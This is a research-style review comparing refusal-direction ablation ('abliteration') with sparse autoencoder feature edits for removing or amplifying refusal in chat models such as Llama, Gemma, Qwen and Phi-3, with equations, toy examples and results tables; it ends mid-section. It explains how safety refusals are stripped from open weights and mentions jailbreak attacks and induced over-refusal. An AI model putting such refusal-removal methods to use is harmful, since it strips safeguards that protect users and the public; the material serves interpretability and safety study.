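# Sparse autoencoder features compared with refusal directions for removing refusal in language models

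## Refusal directions, sparse autoencoder features and how each is edited

Chat models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen refuse some requests because their developers train them to, after the main training on ordinary text. Refusal is easy to remove from models whose weights anyone can download. Since 2024, the usual method has been to find one direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and to delete the component of the activations along it. The model then refuses almost nothing, whether the request concerns fraud, weapons or a harmless matter that only sounds alarming.

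Sparse autoencoders might allow a finer edit than refusal directions. They come from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and split a model's activations into thousands or even millions of features, many of which people can label. If some of these features represent refusing one kind of request, switching them off might remove that kind of refusal while leaving the model's other behavior and general ability unchanged. Experiments can test this, but their results are hard to interpret without knowing what each method changes inside the model.

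### The refusal direction

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream, which is often thousands of numbers long. The vector starts with a fixed value for each token. Each layer then has an attention step, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on one token at a time. Each step reads the vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add to the vector, what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

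Much interpretability work assumes that a network represents concepts as directions in this space. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) combines this assumption with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many almost perpendicular directions. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the concepts overlap somewhat.

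Refusal seemed to fit the picture unusually well. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the request, and averaged each set. The difference between the averages is the refusal direction:

r = mean of h over harmful requests − mean of h over harmless requests

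Here h is one activation of the residual stream, and r always has length one because only its direction matters for deletion. The calculation gives a different candidate for r at every layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues considered only candidates that could also induce refusal and that hardly changed the model's output on harmless prompts, and kept the one that best removed refusal when deleted. Requiring little change on harmless prompts is sensible, but it means the method's small side effects are partly a result of the selection.

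Deleting the direction takes one line of arithmetic. The dot product r·h is a single number, which measures how far h extends along r. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that much of r:

h′ = h − (r·h) r

The edited activation h′ has no component along r, because r·h′ = r·h − (r·h)(r·r) = 0. Arditi and colleagues made this edit at every layer and every token so that the model could never represent the direction.

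The researchers tested deleting the direction r in 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set. Deleting r sharply reduced refusals in every model, and a separate classifier rated many of the resulting answers unsafe. When the researchers instead added r to the activations on harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two edits show that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models. Deleting r barely changed scores on most of the study's benchmarks of general ability.

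Some of these first results already showed incomplete removal. On 159 requests from HarmBench, another test set, the edited Qwen 7B had an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as judged here by HarmBench's own classifier) of 79.2%. The edited Llama-2 7B reached 79.9% without its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, but only 22.6% with it. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but giving the same guidelines to Qwen 7B made almost no difference. The prompt's text therefore cannot fully explain Llama-2's lower rate, and Arditi and colleagues leave the question open.

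The forum post that preceded the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, suggests that many different harmful requests all produce one intermediate "should refuse" signal, which then leads to the refusal. But it adds that the direction r might equally represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that a person could name. Because r is the difference between two averages, it contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, not just refusal.

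Building directional ablation permanently into a model's weights is called abliteration. In late 2026 it is routine, but its results are uneven. Public repositories host many abliterated models, and automated tools produce more. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open models by counting how many of 972 harmful prompts each still refused after editing. After direction-based edits, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it. With a newer technique that fits small weight changes directly, without estimating a direction, the range was 26 points below to 34 above. Repeat runs varied so much that only one of these differences, the direction-based increase in the OLMo family, was distinguishable from noise in every way Young modelled it. Skilled hobbyists often remove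 more refusal than a standard search does. One public edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version. Very large models can be edited too. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, cut refusal by 41 to 89 points on seven benchmarks in a model with 320 billion parameters, although some refusals about violence, sexual content and hate remained after every edit they tried. Developers can defend against abliteration with a form of fine-tuning, cited by Young, that limits the fall in refusal to at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% in unprotected models.

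### Features and three ways to change them

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + f₁(h) d₁ + f₂(h) d₂ + …

h = ĥ + ε

The vector dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, the direction that the feature adds to the residual stream when it is active, and fᵢ(h) is how strongly the feature is active on this input. The b terms are constants. The last line defines the reconstruction error ε, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Training reduces both the squared length of ε and a penalty on feature activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from few features. Training doesn't specify what the features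 should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts on which a feature is active.

The function σ makes the list sparse. In the simplest version, ReLU, it replaces negative numbers with zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs for the Qwen3 chat models using a variant called JumpReLU, in which each feature has its own threshold and counts as inactive below it. A third common design keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features per token. In all three, a feature can be completely off, which accounts for most of the difference between the two kinds of edit.

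Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to discussions of brain science. The features accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term ε. These shares vary between SAEs.

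To edit a feature, one replaces its activation fᵢ(h) with some new value a and leaves all other features as they are. The rebuilt vector then changes by (a − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ. What the model should receive next is a choice. One option is to pass on the edited reconstruction by itself, but then the model loses ε on every token, and the damage from that loss becomes hard to tell apart from the effect of the edit. The remedy is to add ε back, which O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe as an optional step. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image models, reaches the same place by another road: it keeps the original activation and adds only the change that the selected feature brings about. Either way the result is

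h′ = h + (a − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

and the three interventions in the literature differ only in a.

Zero ablation sets a feature's activation a to 0. This removes the feature's contribution and has no effect if the feature was already off. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) zero-ablates a set of features at once by masking their activations.

Clamping sets a feature's activation a to a constant c, whatever the input. O'Brien and colleagues clamp a refusal feature to a high value to make a model refuse more. Others have clamped features to large negative values to suppress a behaviour. Clamping to c = 0 is the same as zero ablation, but clamping to any other value changes the residual stream even where the feature was off.

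Negative scaling sets a to a negative multiple of fᵢ(h). *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether a group of features causes refusal. The edit is stronger where the feature was more active and, like zero ablation, does nothing where the feature was off. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, feature activations are never below zero, so negative clamping and negative scaling both write the reverse of a decoder vector into the residual stream, which the SAE never did in training.

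### An example in two dimensions

As a small example, suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and the SAE has found two features. Feature 1 is refusing, with decoder vector (1, 0), and feature 2 is legal vocabulary, with decoder vector (0, 1). The harmful requests in the researchers' collection were mostly about breaking the law, and the harmless ones were mostly about cooking. If the activations average (4, 3) on the harmful requests and (0, 0) on the harmless ones, the difference is (4, 3). Scaling it to length one gives the refusal direction r = (0.8, 0.6), which is mostly refusal but also contains a good deal of legal vocabulary.

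A harmful prompt at (4, 3) has a dot product with r of 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, so directional ablation subtracts 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) and leaves (0, 0). This removes the refusal, but it also removes all the legal subject matter that the model would need for a sensible answer. Zero ablation of feature 1 leaves (0, 3), which keeps the subject matter without the refusal.

A harmless legal question at (0, 3), which the model would not refuse, has a dot product of 1.8 with r, so directional ablation moves it to (−1.44, 1.92). This removes over a third of its legal content and makes its refusal component negative, which may never happen in the unedited model. Zero ablation leaves the question unchanged because feature 1 was already off.

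Something like the tilt in r occurs in a real model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used an SAE to decompose the refusal direction of one small model and found several features for manners of speaking: hedging, official language, politeness, apology, the first person, and the opening word of a refusal. Only the feature for the opening word wrote the token that carried the causal effect. The refusal direction probably does combine several features, but exactly which ones is uncertain, because they were ranked by correlation and the SAE came from the base version of the model, before chat training.

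There is also behavioural evidence that abliteration affects how models handle harmless inputs. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) gave ordinary and abliterated versions of Gemma and Qwen a betting task, which the ordinary versions never refused in 10,800 decisions. The abliterated Gemma bet on "up" 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence fell in one family and rose in the other. These results show that the edit can change behaviour when there is nothing to refuse, but the experiment did not examine the models' internals, so it does not show whether a tilted r caused the changes.

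So far the example has assumed that the encoder picks up all the refusal, which favors the autoencoder. Suppose it picks up only 2 of the 4 units in the harmful prompt. The reconstruction is then (2, 3), and the other two units are in the error, ε = (2, 0). Zero ablation removes the two units that the encoder found, but the error is added back unchanged, so the result is (2, 3). Half the refusal remains, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing. The edit is still perfectly selective, because it does not change legal vocabulary or harmless prompts, but it is no longer complete. Directional ablation does not depend on the SAE and still gives (0, 0).

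Dropping ε would seem to solve the problem, since the bare reconstruction after the edit is (0, 3). But it would do so by discarding everything else that the SAE fails to rebuild, on every input, harmless ones included. The more usual answer is to push past zero:

| Edit | Harmful prompt (4, 3), encoder finds all 4 units | Harmful prompt (4, 3), encoder finds 2 units | Harmless legal prompt (0, 3) |
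|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1.44, 1.92) |
| Zero ablation of feature 1 | (0, 3) | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Clamping feature 1 to −2 | (−2, 3) | (0, 3) | (−2, 3) |
| Multiplying feature 1 by −1 | (−4, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

Clamping the feature to −2 and multiplying it by −1 both remove the refusal component from the prompt where the encoder detects only half of it, and both overshoot when the encoder detects all of it. On the harmless question, the feature's activation is zero, so multiplying changes nothing, while clamping still shifts the model's activations by two units. Experiments that clamp features therefore test a less selective edit than the word "feature" suggests.

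The example also favors features in another way. If the researchers had chosen better prompts and found r = (1, 0), directional ablation would have turned (4, 3) into (0, 3) and left (0, 3) unchanged, as zero ablation does. Part of the feature edit's advantage therefore comes from using a cleaner direction, and researchers can look for one without an autoencoder, though finding it may not be simple. Young cites a study by Petrov in which the obvious fix, using harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones, produced no working refusal direction.

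### Which edits fit into the weights

Anyone can download an abliterated model and run it without extra software, because directional ablation applies the same operation to every activation. In the two-dimensional example, that operation is multiplication by the fixed matrix I − rrᵀ, whose rows are (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). This matrix maps (4, 3) to (0, 0) and (0, 3) to (−1.44, 1.92), as before.

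A fixed matrix can merge with the matrices that the model already has. Let W be a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream and t its input, so that the stream goes from h to h + Wt. Deleting r from the result gives (I − rrᵀ)h + (I − rrᵀ)Wt. If everything that wrote to the stream earlier has already had the same treatment, h contains nothing along r, and the first term is just h. So it is enough to replace W with

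W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

and to do the same for every other matrix that writes to the stream. Arditi and colleagues show in this way that the weight edit and the run-time edit are equivalent. The argument supposes that the output of each matrix goes straight into the stream. Some newer models rescale it on the way, and there, as Young points out, part of the deleted direction gets through.

Zero ablation cannot be written as multiplication by a fixed matrix. Suppose feature 1 has a threshold of one unit, as it might in a JumpReLU encoder. The activation (4, 0) is above the threshold, so zero ablation sends it to (0, 0). The activation (0.5, 0) is below the threshold, so the feature is off and the activation doesn't change. But any matrix that sends (4, 0) to (0, 0) must also send (0.5, 0) to (0, 0), because (0.5, 0) is one eighth of (4, 0). Adding a constant doesn't help, because zero ablation leaves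 (0, 0) unchanged and the constant would therefore have to be zero. The edit subtracts an amount that depends on the encoder's nonlinear output, so the encoder has to be run on each input.

A simpler alternative to zero-ablating the refusal feature is to scale its decoder vector d to length one and project it out with I − ddᵀ. This edit can be folded into the weights, but it is directional ablation with d in place of r, so it acts on every input, whether or not the feature is active. It subtracts (d·h)d, whereas zero ablation subtracts f(h)d, and the two amounts can differ greatly when features overlap.

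If the second feature in the example is politeness instead of legal vocabulary, its decoder vector might be (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the refusal direction (1, 0). A polite, harmless prompt might sit at (3, 4), which is five units of politeness and no refusing. A good encoder vector for the refusal feature is (1, −0.75), which gives 1 on a unit of refusing and 3 − 3 = 0 on this prompt, so zero ablation leaves the prompt unchanged. Projecting out (1, 0) moves the prompt to (0, 4) and removes part of the politeness. The refusal feature's encoder vector points in a different direction from its decoder vector because it has to cancel the contribution from politeness. The two vectors also differ in real SAEs. In autoencoders for text embeddings, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average cosine similarity of only 0.57 between a feature's encoder and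 decoder vectors, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. The more a feature overlapped with others, the further apart its two vectors tended to be.

This is why most feature edits happen at run time, with the SAE attached to the model while it generates text. Attaching the SAE is a modest inconvenience for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the edit out, because the weights are unchanged. Making the edit permanent takes further training. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models so that chosen features are suppressed on one body of text and keep their normal activity on another. The method was designed to remove hazardous knowledge, not refusal, but it shows what a permanent feature edit involves. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, while the score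 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 61.2% to 60.3%. The fine-tuned weights only approximate the effect of switching the features off, and someone has to choose the training texts.

Two questions remain for experiments. The first is whether switching off the features behind refusals about, say, fraud leaves refusals about weapons in place. This requires that the model keep its kinds of refusal apart and that an SAE find the separation. The second is how much general ability the model loses under feature edits compared with deleting r. Yeo and colleagues treat the dense edit as the upper bound for feature edits. The half-read prompt shows why the two losses are hard to compare fairly. An edit that leaves half the refusal in place may reduce general ability less only because it removes less refusal.

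## The cost of turning up one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

The claim that refusal features are entangled with general ability comes from an experiment that made a model refuse more. O'Brien and colleagues, a group from Microsoft and EleutherAI, wanted a safety measure that developers could switch on while a model runs, without retraining it. They took Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model with extensive safety training, found a feature that seemed to drive its refusals, and held that feature at a high value. The model then refused many more harmful requests, but it also became much worse at history, arithmetic and most other things they tested. They suggest in the abstract that refusal features may be "more deeply entangled with general language model capabilities than previously understood". If so, switching off such a feature to remove refusal should also reduce general ability.

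### One feature, clamped high

The SAE had 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active on any one token. The researchers trained it on the residual stream after the model's sixth layer because SAEs trained on the other layers they tried had much higher training loss. They added the reconstruction error back after each edit.

To find a refusal feature, the researchers gave the model one stock request for weapon-making instructions, which it refused, and collected the 52 features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped each feature in turn to 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a test set of safe and unsafe requests, many of them framed as role play or hypothetical scenarios. The unedited model refused 57.5% of the unsafe prompts in this sample. Only eight of the 52 features raised that rate by more than five percentage points. The main experiments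 use the strongest, which raised it to 97%. WildGuard also covers privacy violations, misinformation and hateful language, so a feature found in a single refusal about weapons evidently affects many other kinds of refusal.

For the full evaluation, the researchers clamped the feature to 10 as a compromise and to 12 for the most refusal. They measured general ability with MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). The table also includes two alternatives, a system prompt with safety instructions and clamping only when a classifier flags the prompt as unsafe.

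| Phi-3 Mini | Refuses unsafe WildGuard prompts | Refuses safe WildGuard prompts | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |
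| Clamped to 12 only on flagged prompts | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 84.7% |

Turning the feature up from 10 to 12 raised refusal of unsafe prompts by about 5 points. It also raised over-refusal of safe prompts by 28 points and lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 36% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Clamping the feature also helped against Crescendo, an attack in which a second model leads the conversation step by step toward a harmful request. The average success rate fell from 55.9% to 42.7% at a clamp of 10 and to 32.6% at 12. But the system prompt brought it down to 29.4% with almost no loss of accuracy, so clamping seems to lose more accuracy for similar protection.

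Phi-3 Mini lost accuracy because it answered questions wrongly. The researchers checked whether it was refusing to answer the test questions and found no refusals. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other. The SAE itself doesn't explain the loss, since the model scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K with the SAE attached and nothing clamped, close to its normal results. With the feature clamped, accuracy fell in every broad subject area. World history fell from 81.4% to 27.0%. College mathematics fell only from 35% to 30%, but the unedited model was already so weak there that its score had little room to fall.

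The damage depends heavily on the clamp value, and mild clamping can leave arithmetic nearly intact, at least in this model. In a separate test against GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string of text to a harmful request, the researchers clamped two refusal features at once, but to much lower values. At a clamp of 4, the attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, MMLU lost 3 points, and GSM8K rose slightly. At 6, attack success was 3.3%, MMLU had lost 7 points, and GSM8K had lost less than one. Clamping the same pair to 12 reduced GSM8K to 8.3%.

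### Whether refusal is to blame

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the damage was specific to refusal. They picked another of the 52 candidates, a feature for Western philosophy with no obvious connection to safety. When they clamped it to a high value, Phi-3 Mini brought philosophy into unrelated answers. It answered a question about canceling a mobile subscription by discussing Kant, and it credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Benchmark accuracy fell about as much as it had with the refusal feature, and in some cases more.

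In the initial search, the philosophy feature lowered refusals of unsafe prompts from 57.5% to 34% but raised refusals of safe prompts from 5.8% to 30%. A change in caution should move both rates in the same direction, so it is more likely that the model was missing the point of the questions and the classifier counted some of its rambling as refusal.

As a second control, the researchers repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a newly trained SAE. At a clamp of 2.5, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%. Over-refusal was milder than in Phi-3 Mini, rising from 3.1% to 11.9% on WildGuard and staying at 8.0% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. (The paper's summary table lists the XSTest figure at this clamp as 60.65%, apparently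 copied from the GSM8K column; the full results give 8.0%.) Raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by only 2 points, but GSM8K fell to 7.1%.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude from these two controls that the losses reflect the limits of feature steering in general, and not clearly a conflict between safety and ability. This conclusion fits awkwardly with the abstract's remark about entangled refusal features, but the controls support it better. If steering a philosophy feature does as much harm, the harm is weak evidence of a problem specific to refusal. Still, one philosophy feature is a small comparison group. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same layer, which the researchers did not try, would have been more informative. If that had done equal damage, the cause would be the size of the added vector, regardless of what the feature represents.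 The researchers say they cannot explain the losses mechanistically.

### Steering only when a classifier calls for it

One remedy is to turn up the feature only on unsafe prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by first running a classifier on each prompt. If it classifies the prompt as unsafe, they set the feature to 12. Otherwise, the activations bypass the SAE.

Most of the side effects disappeared. Over-refusal on WildGuard fell from 68.4% to 9.1%, the MMLU score recovered to 66.2%, and the GSM8K score was slightly above normal (last row of the table). The model still refused 85.9% of unsafe prompts, 10 points less than with constant clamping, because the classifier let some unsafe prompts through.

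The edit still does its full damage on any prompt that the classifier wrongly flags, and an attacker who can fool the classifier gets the unprotected model. The test also favored the method, because the classifier came from the makers of WildGuard and the researchers used the same model to judge the refusals. But the result does show that nearly all of the lost accuracy came from turning up the feature on prompts where there was no reason to refuse.

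### What carries over to removing refusal

When the refusal feature is off during a math problem, clamping it to 12 still adds 12 times its decoder vector at every token, while zero ablation leaves the model's answer unchanged. The accuracy columns in the table therefore mostly measure the effect of adding that vector, which zero ablation doesn't do.

This argument needs the feature to be silent, or nearly so, on ordinary text. Another of O'Brien and colleagues' experiments bears on that. Instead of clamping the feature, they multiplied whatever value the encoder gave it. Multiplying by 100 hardly affected ability: MMLU went from 68.8% to 67.7% and GSM8K from 82.5% to 82.4%. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU to 1.8%. Multiplication has no effect on a value of zero, so the encoder must assign the feature some small value on ordinary exam questions. (The researchers multiplied the value before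 activation, so part of it may be too weak to count as activity in normal use.)

Multiplying the feature's activation by 100 adds 99 times its usual contribution to the residual stream, and this lowered the MMLU score by about one point. Zero ablation subtracts that contribution once. Unless the model is far more sensitive to losing the feature than to gaining it, removing the feature should lower the score too little to measure. This rough estimate extrapolates from one feature in one small model, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test it. Direct measurements of how removal affects performance come from other models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

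Removing the feature might not reduce refusal much either. Pushing the model hard enough along a direction can force a refusal even if the model normally relies on other features to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues found two features that could each cause refusal on its own, and they take this as a sign that natural refusals don't depend on a single feature. In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same style of search to choose features to ablate in Gemma 3 1B. Ablating them raised the attack success rate only from 6.7% to 8.0%, while deleting the refusal direction raised it to 33.9%.

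Negative clamping, unlike zero ablation, can do damage even where the feature is silent. One example comes from Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, who included such an edit among the baselines for their own method. They clamped 40 features that were more active on harmful prompts than on safe ones to a negative value in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The aim was to make the model safer, so these need not be refusal features. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the score fell only from 50% to 48%. On MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation, it fell from 7.25 to 3.06. Multiple-choice tests can miss most of the damage from an edit, which is a problem for studies that measure little else. (Ding and colleagues label this baseline with O'Brien's name, but it suppresses features where O'Brien amplified one, so it isn't a replication.)

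Another 2024 project, which O'Brien and colleagues cite as a counterpart to theirs, tried to weaken refusal in Phi-3 Mini. The researchers recovered a refusal direction by comparing the model's weights with those of a publicly available abliterated copy. They then rebuilt that direction from a few features of their own SAEs. The features looked plausible; one, for example, was most active on apologies. The researchers deleted the rebuilt direction from the residual stream at every layer and tested the model's responses to harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

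The rebuilt direction removed refusal better than the one they had recovered, and deleting it left the MMLU score intact, whereas amplifying a refusal feature in the same model nearly halved the score. The comparison is loose, because the two groups used different SAEs and layers. The second group also used features to build a cleaner dense direction and then applied directional ablation, instead of switching the features off. The result supports the idea that a refusal direction contains unnecessary material, but it doesn't test zero ablation.

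The evaluation was also limited. The researchers used only MMLU to test ability. They did not test multi-step arithmetic, open-ended writing or over-refusal, or break the results down by type of harm. The safety scores came from one classifier and 100 responses. Results got worse with more or fewer features, and the researchers doubted that the findings were robust. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which misses refusals that are worded differently. When *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a similar phrase list with an independent judge on 160 responses, the list caught only 57.5% of the refusals. At the highest steering strength, the list and the judge agreed half the time, because the model produced repetitive nonsense that contained no refusal phrases.

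### Later attempts to strengthen refusal

Two later studies report better trade-offs than O'Brien's. Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, claim that the trade-off can be avoided. Using Llama-3 8B and an SAE with 65,536 features, they ran 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the model and ranked features by how much, and how consistently, their activations differed within the pairs. They then suppressed features that were more active on harmful prompts and amplified those that were more active on harmless ones. They report that safety improved by 18.9% and usefulness by 11.1%.

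The improvement in usefulness is compatible with the losses in Phi-3 Mini because Bhargav and Zhu used a different test, AlpacaEval 2.0, which estimates how often people would prefer a model's answers to those of a reference model. They did not run MMLU or GSM8K, where O'Brien and colleagues found the largest losses. They also chose features and steering strengths by trying several and comparing the safety and usefulness scores, so some of the reported gain may come from picking the best of many attempts. And a feature that is active on harmful prompts could represent either the harmful subject or the model's tendency to refuse to discuss it. Suppressing the second kind would weaken refusal, so the ranking alone may not identify the right features to edit for safety.

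Ding and colleagues use a more elaborate method. For each prompt, they first let the unedited model begin its answer and find the features that support that beginning. They then zero those features throughout the final answer and amplify a fixed set of refusal features during its first few tokens. They tested this on harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks, such as screenplays and security audits. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of harmful answers fell from 90.3% to 26.3%, and explicit refusals rose from 3.7% to 63.7%. This is a base model that rarely refused before the edits, so its starting point differs from Phi-3 Mini's.

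Applied to every prompt, the method was still expensive:

| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Unedited | Edited on every prompt | Edited only when the gate opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Refusals of matching safe requests | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 40.0% | 35.1% | 40.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |

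The losses on multiple-choice questions were smaller than Phi-3 Mini's at either clamp value, but the tests and models differ too much for a direct comparison. The drop on MT-Bench was severe, and the ability to follow precise instructions, such as a required format, roughly halved.

The last column shows the results with a gate that Ding and colleagues added. It works much like O'Brien's classifier but uses the SAE's own features to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. The gate removed nearly all of the side effects while keeping nearly all of the safety gain. In their tests, it opened on 99.3% of the harmful prompts and 3.5% of the harmless ones, so the model almost always ran unedited on ordinary requests.

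## Small feature sets against the refusal direction in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

The Phi-3 Mini experiments mostly tested the effect of amplifying a refusal feature. In a paper at EMNLP in November 2025, Yeo and colleagues instead suppressed refusal features in two chat models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's larger Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they also deleted the refusal direction from the same models. Suppressing about twenty features was enough to make both models answer harmful requests they normally refuse. It did less damage than deleting the direction in Gemma, but more in Llama.

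The group wanted to explain refusal, and removed it mainly to check that they had found its causes. Because of that aim, they made several choices that limit the study's use for comparing the two kinds of edit.

### Choosing about twenty features

Yeo and colleagues used two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which cover the residual stream at every layer. Both were trained on the base models, which have not had chat training. Llama Scope has about 33,000 features per layer, roughly a million in all, and very few of them relate to refusal.

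To reduce the number of candidate features, the researchers computed the refusal direction in the usual way and, at each layer, kept the few features whose decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity to it. These features point only partly in the refusal direction. In feature sets that the group later built for separate kinds of harm, the average similarity was about 0.2, while two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

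Similarity alone does not show that a feature causes anything, so Yeo and colleagues ranked the remaining candidates by their estimated effect on the model's output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* illustrates this limit of similarity with its single causal feature.

The direct way to measure such an effect is activation patching. Researchers run the model on a harmful request, replace one feature's activation with its value from a run in which the model complies, and see how the output changes. Yeo and colleagues judged the output by its first token, because refusals usually start with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliant answers with something like "Here". Their measure was

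m = P(first token of the compliant answer) − P("I")

If a feature supports refusal, giving it the value from the compliant run should raise m. But each feature needs its own run of the model, which is impractical with a million features. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate based on slopes:

estimated effect of feature i = (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) × ∂m/∂fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation in the run that ends in refusal, and fᵢ′ is its activation in the compliant run. The derivative measures how quickly m changes as the activation changes. One backward pass through the network, a calculation also used in training, gives the derivatives for every feature at once, so the whole estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Neel Nanda introduced the method in 2023, according to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026).

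Estimating a feature's effect from the slope can go wrong when the model's response levels off. Suppose the probability of "I" rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a feature's activation goes from 0 to 2, then stays at 1. The activation is 4 in the refusing run and 0 in the compliant one. Patching the feature would cut the probability from 1 to 0, but the slope at 4 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describe this failure. Yeo and colleagues adopted the usual remedy, which is to average the slope at several points between the two activations. Here the slope is ½ between 0 and 2 and zero between 2 and 4, so the average is ¼. Multiplying by the change in activation, −4, gives the correct effect of −1.

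Averaging doesn't remove every error. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested the basic slope estimate on models with up to 9 billion parameters and traced most of its error to how later layers respond to the change. They add that an SAE's encoder introduces more error, which they did not measure. The ranking therefore identifies likely causes that only the edit itself can confirm.

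Attribution patching normally needs a harmful prompt and a harmless one of the same length. Yeo and colleagues avoided this requirement by running each harmful prompt twice, once normally and once with the refusal direction deleted, and treating the second run as the compliant one. The refusal direction therefore determines both the candidate features and the effect they must explain, and the method selects the features that best account for the result of deleting the direction. This is why the group regards directional ablation as an upper bound and feature edits as attempts to approximate it.

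The group acknowledges that a poor refusal direction will lead to poor features. A feature that matters for refusal but points in a different direction never becomes a candidate. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) points out that methods of this kind also miss safety features that should be active but that a jailbreak has suppressed, because they choose among features already active on a prompt.

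### Why either step alone did worse

Choosing features only by their similarity to the refusal direction, from all layers at once, worked on Llama but failed on Gemma. Yeo and colleagues think this favored features from the layer the direction came from. Features in other layers may matter more for refusal even if they resemble the direction less, so the combined method keeps some candidates from every layer.

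Attribution patching alone removed much less refusal. It scores features only by their effect on the first token of the answer, while a refusal spans many tokens. Any feature that makes "Here" a more likely opening than "I" can score well, even if it is unrelated to refusal. In Gemma, the top features often concerned creativity or programming syntax. Restricting the candidates to features near the refusal direction excludes most of these.

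The group also tried selecting features without using the refusal direction, by picking those whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless prompts. Bhargav and Zhu's ranking is similar. The group's method often selected irrelevant features, and editing them reduced Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.2% to 23.2%.

### How much refusal the features removed

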